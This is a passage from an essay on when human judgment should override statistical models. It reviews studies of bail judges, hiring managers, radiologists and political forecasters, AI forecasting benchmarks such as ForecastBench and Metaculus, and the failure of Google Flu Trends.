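The best evidence that overrides help when data are scarce comes from *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), which studied a car parts retailer that let its merchants overrule a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. However, the merchants did better than the tool for products in the growth stage of their life cycle, and worse for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining.

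A growing product has a short sales record, which is a poor guide to future sales. If a part sells 10 units in its first quarter, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, a tool that averages past sales would forecast 23 for the fourth. A merchant who knows that many cars that use the part are about to leave warranty might expect 60. Once the part has sold steadily for five years, the average is hard to improve on, and the merchant's impressions mostly add error.

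This suggests a simple policy of allowing overrides for new products but not for old ones. Although the part is new to the tool, the merchant has probably watched many earlier parts go through the same stages, so the difficulty is a shortage of records more than structural novelty. The result therefore doesn't show that people are good at predicting things unlike anything they have seen. If the merchant's advantage comes from counting cars, the retailer could also add that count to the tool.

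### Bail judges

A bail judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released, and neither does a parole board that refuses release. In sales forecasting, by contrast, the actual figures arrive whether or not anyone changed the forecast. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around the missing outcomes, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

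An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The method relies on the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. All the judges therefore see similar defendants, and the most lenient judges release nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the share who would misbehave if the court released everybody. They repeated this for only the defendants below a given risk score to estimate the share if the court released exactly those. They could then compare each judge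 with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that judges didn't look worse merely for being lenient.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

That last figure has a standard error of 14 points, so it could easily be a narrow majority. The overall rates support the same conclusion, however. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply a misconduct rate of only about 9% among the people they jailed, had they been released. That figure has a standard error of roughly six points because of the uncertainty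 in the 14.7%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, for defendants with similar risk scores, and had no more experience on average. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of the cases did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges either. A court that kept the record Meehl asked for could therefore learn something about whose overrides to trust, although the estimates for individual judges are noisy.

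To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the first, much as Goldberg had compared judges with models of themselves. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so their departures from their usual pattern contained real information. Departures by the other judges, who did worse than the model, were mostly noise.

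Some of that noise had identifiable sources. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

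These judges had less private information than the expert in the broken-leg example. They generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had questioned each defendant at length might have done better, but the results for unstructured interviews in Grove's review give little reason to expect it.

### Hiring managers

Overrides seem to go badly even in hiring, where the interviewer meets the applicant. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms in *Discretion in Hiring* that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they wanted. Retention mattered a great deal because the firms paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who had already left had stayed no more than 99 days.

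Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%. Still, the 445 managers often hired an applicant rated yellow when a green one was available, or a red one ahead of both. Managers who made such exceptions at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even in comparisons within the same location and among similar pools of applicants.

This compares managers with one another, so it doesn't prove that any particular exception was a mistake. Some managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants happened to be weak. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellow ones, but the 4% estimate is too noisy to mean much.

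The firms' records didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result still held among pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely. It may not apply to skilled work, where a manager's impression could be more useful.

### Whether they had other aims

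These comparisons all score people on one outcome, but the people may have had other goals. A manager might hire someone who will quit sooner but works faster. A judge might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. An override that looks like a bad prediction could therefore be a sensible decision.

When staff at the retailer that supplied some of the sales forecasts adjusted them upward, the average error doubled from 32% to 65%, which seemed too large an increase for incompetence to explain. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shelves would rarely be empty. If they expected to sell 500 units, they might write down 550. Scoring that number against actual sales was unfair to them, but the company called it a forecast, and other managers could easily have taken it for one.

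The objection is weaker for the hiring managers. Hoffman and colleagues also had a measure of output per hour, such as calls handled or forms entered, for 62,427 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and the estimate was slightly negative and close to zero.

It is weaker still for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Racial fairness doesn't justify the overrides either. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

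Judges may also want to avoid blame, a motive that misconduct rates don't measure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to their earlier behavior, and misconduct hardly changed.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail judges' decisions with and without explicit recommendations. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's interpretation is that judges can more easily defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm recommended release.

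An override rate is a poor measure of how much judges disagree with a model's predictions. A judge may detain someone she believes is harmless, or release someone only because she can blame the algorithm if something goes wrong. Fear of blame may explain some bad overrides, but it is a weak reason to allow them.

The objection is much stronger for other decisions, such as sentencing. A sentencing judge may legitimately consider punishment and the harm done as well as the risk of reoffending, and Angelova and colleagues say their method would work poorly there. If an algorithm predicts only reoffending, its predictions can't show that the judge was wrong to override it.

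### How people weigh a model's advice

Even someone who has valuable information and whose only aim is to decide correctly must judge how much weight to give the model's answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the contextual information.

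Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. The AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading both reflect the shadow. Counting it once gives odds of 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence triples the odds twice, which gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

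Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who has the AI's prediction.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found overconfidence again in a later experiment on online fact-checking. People responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, together with its prediction. Unlike the X-ray result, this favours showing people the prediction, although the benefit was negligible compared with that of automating the confident cases.

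Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, and there were signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something.

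The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The combination tended to beat both when people were better alone. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know the subject well enough to beat the AI are probably also better at telling when it is wrong.

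Those comparisons are between whole tasks, so overrides could help in a few unfamiliar cases without the benefit showing up in the results. To find out, a hospital would have to score its doctors' overrides in such cases separately, as the car-parts experiment did for new products.

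## Forecasting contests between experts, statistical models and language models

World politics produces more unfamiliar cases than a hospital ward does. There are too few earlier examples of a particular government falling, or of a particular country testing its first nuclear weapon, to fit a statistical model. Since the 1980s, researchers have scored people's forecasts of such events, at first against simple statistical rules and recently against language models.

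### Tetlock's 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast political and economic events over almost 20 years, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains that a question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. His lowest benchmark was a "chimp" that gave every outcome a one-third probability.

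The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, yet they barely beat random guessing. They did no better in their own field than outside it, and longer experience didn't help. But they did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

The experts may have known more than their narrow win over the chimp suggests, because overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up three squared errors, so the chimp, which gives each outcome an equal chance, always scores 0.67. Suppose the true chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. An expert who states exactly those chances will score 0.62 on average. An expert who ranks the outcomes correctly but states 70%, 20% and 10% will average 0.68, which is worse than the chimp.

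A rule that simply predicted more of the recent past beat the experts. Time-series models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities, beat them by a wide margin. Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the answer options narrow, which helped random guessing by ruling out absurd forecasts, such as an economy growing a million per cent. The experts were also filling in a survey, probably without much thought. That is a reasonable excuse for doing no better than random guessing, but a weaker one for losing to a rule that required no thought.

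To compare thinking styles, Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's contrast between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them, making 59% of the change that their own earlier statements logically required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If those statements implied a drop from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would go down to about 56% and a typical hedgehog only to about 72%. A hospital or ministry that expects conditions to change would therefore prefer a forecaster who thinks like a fox.

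It may not need to find one, though. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes went in different directions. Foxes also overestimated probabilities when Tetlock divided the question of Canada's possible breakup into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities added up to 2.09 on average instead of 1.

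Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts in the book did better than random guessing, though they had trouble beating people from other fields and rules based on past rates of change. They therefore reject the conclusion, drawn by many reviewers, that experts are useless. The book also didn't show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it contained no data on such forecasts.

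### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock also collected some longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he asked the same about changes to borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the three horizons. The first column of scores is for a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, the overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

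| Topic | Same rate for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Changes to borders | 0.128 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation had 40% less error than the other forecasters, but specialists in border conflicts had no advantage. Errors on border questions grew two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

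A plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes physical steps, such as enriching uranium, that specialists understand and can partly observe. Their knowledge resembles the well-tested theory for which Dawes, Faust and Meehl made an exception. Specialists have no comparable theory for predicting when a secession will succeed.

The evidence is thin, however. There were only 15 proliferation specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues' significance tests also count the same country at all three horizons, although a country that tested a bomb within five years had also done so within 25. They considered alternative histories to see how fragile the result was. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

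### Why geopolitics is hard for formulas

Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly" domain. Much of the relevant information, such as a leader's resolve, is hard to quantify, and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. Suppose 30 of 40 past independence referendums passed, but only one of the five in rich democracies did. The estimated chance that the next one in a rich democracy passes is 75% based on all 40 referendums and 20% based on only those five. Someone has to choose which referendums to count before a formula can calculate the chance.

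For these reasons they thought people would and should keep making such forecasts. They still gave algorithms an important role in combining many people's forecasts and supplying estimates for people to consider.

In a 2010 reply to Tetlock in the journal *Critical Review*, a political scientist who builds models of bargaining disputed that formal models were so limited. He pointed to hundreds of forecasts that he and others had made in real time and published in peer-reviewed work, and wrote that such models had beaten both experts and rival models. Part of this record is hard for outsiders to check because some of the forecasts were for the CIA, which has kept their dates secret. These models also usually rely on experts to estimate what each party wants, how much it cares and how much influence it has. If the models do predict better, that is further evidence that experts, like Einhorn's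 pathologists, are better at supplying inputs than at combining them.

The largest test of human forecasters had a similar division of labour. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group forecast hundreds of events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. One question, cited in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organizers chose questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won with the help of thousands of volunteers, the most accurate of whom became known as superforecasters.

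People supplied the forecasts and an algorithm combined them. Tetlock, who had documented experts' overconfidence, took part himself, starting from the algorithm's answers and adjusting those he disagreed with. He recalls in Collins's *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* that he would have come second if he had left the answers alone, but his adjustments moved him down to about 35th place.

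### Adding statistical models to a crowd

IARPA's next competition tested whether statistical models could improve on a crowd. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry called SAGE. Between April and November 2019, 1,085 people recruited online forecast 398 events, from exchange rates and flu cases to elections. Of these, 538 used a control platform without any models. The other 547 used SAGE, where some saw only historical data and others also saw a model's forecast.

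SAGE then combined the people's forecasts with the models', giving a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a time series and four on others. A model therefore has the most influence on questions that few people have answered. Suppose the people's average forecast is 30% and a time-series model's is 60%. If eight people have answered, the combined forecast is 45%. If 40 have answered, it is 35%.

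The best SAGE forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, on a scale from 0 to 2, about 10% better than the best control forecasts, which scored 0.3398. Most of this gain came from using more people's forecasts and averaging them better, rather than from combining people with machines. SAGE's winning method used the forecasts of all 1,085 people, while the control used only its own 538. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the larger pool and better averaging would have produced 97% of the gain without including any model in the final average.

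Some of those people had seen a model's forecast before answering, so the models may also have helped indirectly. Groups that could see one produced combined forecasts 6% better than groups that could not. Adding the models' forecasts to the final average improved it by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Among individuals, only the more skilled forecasters did better with a model's forecast, probably because they could tell when to ignore it.

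Benjamin and colleagues also tried to learn when to defer to the crowd instead of the model. On the 153 comparable questions, the models were about as accurate as the average of the human forecasts, but less accurate than the best method of combining them. The models and the people did well on different questions, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.3, so always choosing the more accurate of the two forecasts would have improved accuracy a great deal. But no feature of the questions or the data clearly predicted which forecast would be more accurate. Late in the contest, a model trained to identify the machine forecasts that would beat the crowd had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than chance.

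The models were simple. About 45% of the questions had an obvious time series behind them, and on those, an average of two standard methods beat a neural network. More elaborate methods needed many resolved questions to train on, and there were hardly any in the first few months. New kinds of questions also arrived with a few hours' notice. Bad data caused more trouble than the choice of model. Some official sources, including the OECD, revised their past figures whenever they published new ones, so the ground truth changed during the contest.

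### Elections

Election models have plenty of polls to draw on but few results to learn from. The United States held only 20 presidential elections from 1948 through 2024. With three predictors, the formula for excess error from the discussion of small samples implies that fitting the weights adds error equal to 3/16, or 19%, of the noise. With ten predictors, the added error is 10/9, or 111%, of the noise. A forecaster could add elections from other countries, but then has to decide whether an election in Portugal, for example, is a useful precedent for one in the United States.

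*Predicting Elections* (Andreas Graefe, 2018) compares several sources of forecasts for the four American presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. Graefe collected 452 expert forecasts of the popular vote. The typical expert's error was 7% larger than that of a simple average of the polls on the same day. Yet 62% of the forecasts were right about whether the polls were too high or too low, so the experts knew something that wasn't reflected in the polls.

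Experts paid too little attention to what political scientists call the fundamentals, such as the state of the economy and how long a party has held office. Combining experts and polls with a forecast from the fundamentals cut the experts' error by 24% and the polls' by 19%. The 452 forecasts cover only four elections, so a single surprising result could change these figures substantially. Still, the polls, the experts and the fundamentals each added information that a forecast based on only one of them would have missed.

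### Language models enter the contests

Time-series models need a series of past measurements, which geopolitical questions often lack, so geopolitical forecasting remained mostly a human job. A language model, like those in Microsoft's diagnostic system, does not need a table of past cases for the question. It can read the news about a coalition negotiation, look up how long earlier ones took, and give a probability.

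The forecasting system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several language models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

In July 2026, Cassi's system ranked first among AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable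 from superforecasters overall.

This came sooner than many people had expected. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which the forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Tests of whether the AI systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and around 0.15 for the xAI and Google systems. A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that too few questions have resolved to tell them apart. The Institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for AI.

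### Was the comparison fair?

The sharpest objections came from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasts. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although Tetlock's project had found that teams do better than individuals.

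The newer AI systems and the superforecasters also had no questions in common, as the company's Warren Hatch reports in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. ForecastBench corrects for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.0220. The correction works if beating the market was equally hard in both periods. If traders now use AI too, markets may have become harder to beat, and the comparison would then favor the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in 2024.

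Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked part of this in *The Copier Line* and found that forecasters tend to do better against the market when its price is far from 0 or 1. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of prices changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006. On this one measure of difficulty, the difference in questions seems less serious than the age of the human forecasts.

Another objection is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, so a system could score well just by copying it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older language model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

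Seeing the market price helps models a lot. ForecastBench reports scores as an index, (1 − √adjusted Brier score) × 100, on which always forecasting 50% scores about 50. Dominus found that the benchmark's own baseline models averaged 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

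But the superforecasters had seen the market price too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, so the objection doesn't favour either side. It does mean that the scores measure how much a forecaster can add to a market, rather than how well anyone forecasts from scratch. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to adding something. Considered alone, each beat the market by a small but statistically significant margin.

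Many market questions also have little to do with unprecedented events. The Institute values these questions because they often require judgment about novel, one-off situations. Good Judgment replies that the examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Traders already considered half of the market questions nearly settled, pricing them within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

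Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times* on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while traders put it in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because raising a forecast from 93% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.005 if the event happens and results in the worst possible score if it doesn't.

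The Institute announced that a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026 would replace the old baseline. No results from the new round had appeared by early December.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the two main problems with ForecastBench. It has a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI bots during the same season, and hides the team's forecasts from the bots. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

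Metaculus compares the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. If the bots' median forecast is 66%, the professionals' is 80%, and the event happens, the bots score about −19.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
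|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The intervals up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, which implies the interval in the last row. The professionals, who had won decisively a year earlier, were still ahead, but by so little that the bots could easily be the better forecasters.

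Metaculus reports that in spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and better on questions with a numerical answer, though only 21 questions were numerical.

Professionals do better against bots as individuals than as a team. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Averaging forecasts helps the bots more than the professionals, but only when the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten bots.

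Hatch is right that these professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters, who work in teams and must answer at least 100 questions to qualify. But that difference seems unlikely to show that people are clearly ahead. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), where he noted that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's main summer contest. He works with a company that makes one of those bots.

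The contests don't test every kind of forecast a decision-maker might need. A government considering a new vaccine rule wants to know what would happen with and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he interviewed thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

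Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a rule would have. If governments adopt strict vaccine rules during bad outbreaks, deaths may be higher when a rule is in place, even if it saves lives. The Institute is therefore testing AI systems on a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country.

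### Forecasting AI itself

Progress in AI is hard for every kind of forecaster to predict. The field has only a few years of relevant history, and AI now contributes to its own development, so past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones.

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

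Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. If each group had stated its figure as a single forecast, the Brier scores would have been 0.95 and 0.84. The specialists would still have scored very badly, even though they gave the correct outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

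Benjamin Todd found the same ranking in October 2026, when he scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI specialists did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the figure at $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and it had reached 94% by September.

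In Tetlock's book, specialists had no advantage in their own fields. These results are weaker evidence for giving questions about AI to specialists than they seem, because all the forecasts were affected by the same large surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. Anyone inclined to predict rapid progress would have done well on most of them. The company heads may have come closest because they had better information, or because they always predict rapid progress and were right this time. More questions from the same 18 months can't show which explanation is correct.

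The ranking also changes with the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, while AI experts said 2030 and the public 2033. The superforecasters were the least wrong in this case. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them thought an AI win on ForecastBench would mean little, because the baseline was old and many of the questions were about data series.

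Superforecasters probably have trouble with AI partly because they start by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are. This habit serves them well elsewhere, since most political situations don't change much in a few months, and Metaculus recommends it in the instructions it gives its own bots. The advice stops being good when the process that produces the outcomes changes.

Language models don't seem to avoid the problem. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. If the model's and the expert's forecasts are both far too low, neither deferring to the expert nor averaging the two helps. Some of the experts Alexander spoke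 to doubted that anything needed fixing. Even a perfect forecaster will sometimes give a 5% chance to something that happens, but would not miss in the same direction year after year.

### The changed choice

Human forecasters used to handle one-off events almost by default, because no formula existed for them. That made sense when the alternative was a time-series model with no past data to fit, but it no longer does, because a team of language-model bots now forecasts about as accurately as a team of professionals on Metaculus's mix of questions. Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. When two sources are equally accurate, the deferral rule favours the cheaper one.

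An expert can still be useful alongside a language model by knowing something that isn't in any text the model can find, or by making different mistakes. When their mistakes differ, it is usually better to combine the two forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues found with language models that even the less accurate source can improve a combined forecast. A simple statistical model may also be worth including where a good data series exists.

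## Deployed models that failed when conditions changed

Forecasting contests score predictions soon after they are made, but once a model is in daily use, months can pass before anyone compares its predictions with what happened, and conditions may change in the meantime. Google's flu estimates, Epic's sepsis alerts, many COVID-19 models and Waymo's driverless cars all had problems. The cases differ in what had changed, how long people took to notice, what could have warned them, and whether an expert or a simpler rule did better.

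Famous failures don't show how often models fail, because hospitals and newspapers have little reason to report that a model is still working. In most of these cases, nobody made the same predictions at the same time as the model, so the failures also don't show that a person would have done better.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched a service that used people's searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes that share every week from doctors' reports, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Google's engineers compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the estimates had a correlation of 0.97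 with the CDC's figures when Google tested them on the following year.

Choosing 45 searches from 50 million risked including some that matched the flu only by chance. If just one unrelated search in a million happened to rise and fall with the flu, there would be 50 of them, more than the model used. *The Parable of Google Flu*, which Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues published in 2014, describes the model's first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector" and reports that the engineers had to weed out searches about high school basketball, which also has a winter season.

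The swine flu pandemic of 2009 began in spring. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) added up how far the weekly share of visits that were for flu exceeded its normal level. The total for the first wave was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that the model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the swine flu pandemic to 0.29 in the first wave. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia had made up nearly half of the model's search volume, and people with swine flu made fewer of them. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked doctor visits closely. A flu specialist might have relied on those searches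 from the start, though nobody tested that in advance.

Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 searches and was fitted to data that included the first wave. The new model failed for much longer, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Olson and colleagues report that in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a peak of 10.6% of visits, when the actual peak was 6.1% and came three weeks earlier. The overestimates became widely known only in February 2013, about 18 months after they began, when *Nature* reported them.

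Anyone could have found the overestimation sooner by subtracting one public series from the other. If a model is equally likely to miss high or low each week, and its errors are independent, the chance of ten high misses in a row is about one in a thousand. Google's errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so ten high misses would have been weaker evidence of bias than that figure suggests, but detecting the bias did not require 18 months.

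Lazer and colleagues blame the overestimates on two decisions by Google, which they summarize in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google modified its search engine, and it left the CDC's earlier reports out of its flu model. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could have increased flu searches without an increase in flu, which would be a concept shift caused by Google itself. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the search terms its model used. The usual alternative explanation, a media panic about flu, is unlikely to account for two years of overestimates, though it could account for one bad winter.

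The search data was still useful when combined with the CDC's own delayed figures. In Lazer and colleagues' test, Google's estimates missed by 0.49 percentage points on average, and a model based on the CDC figures alone missed by 0.31. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23.

### This week equals last week

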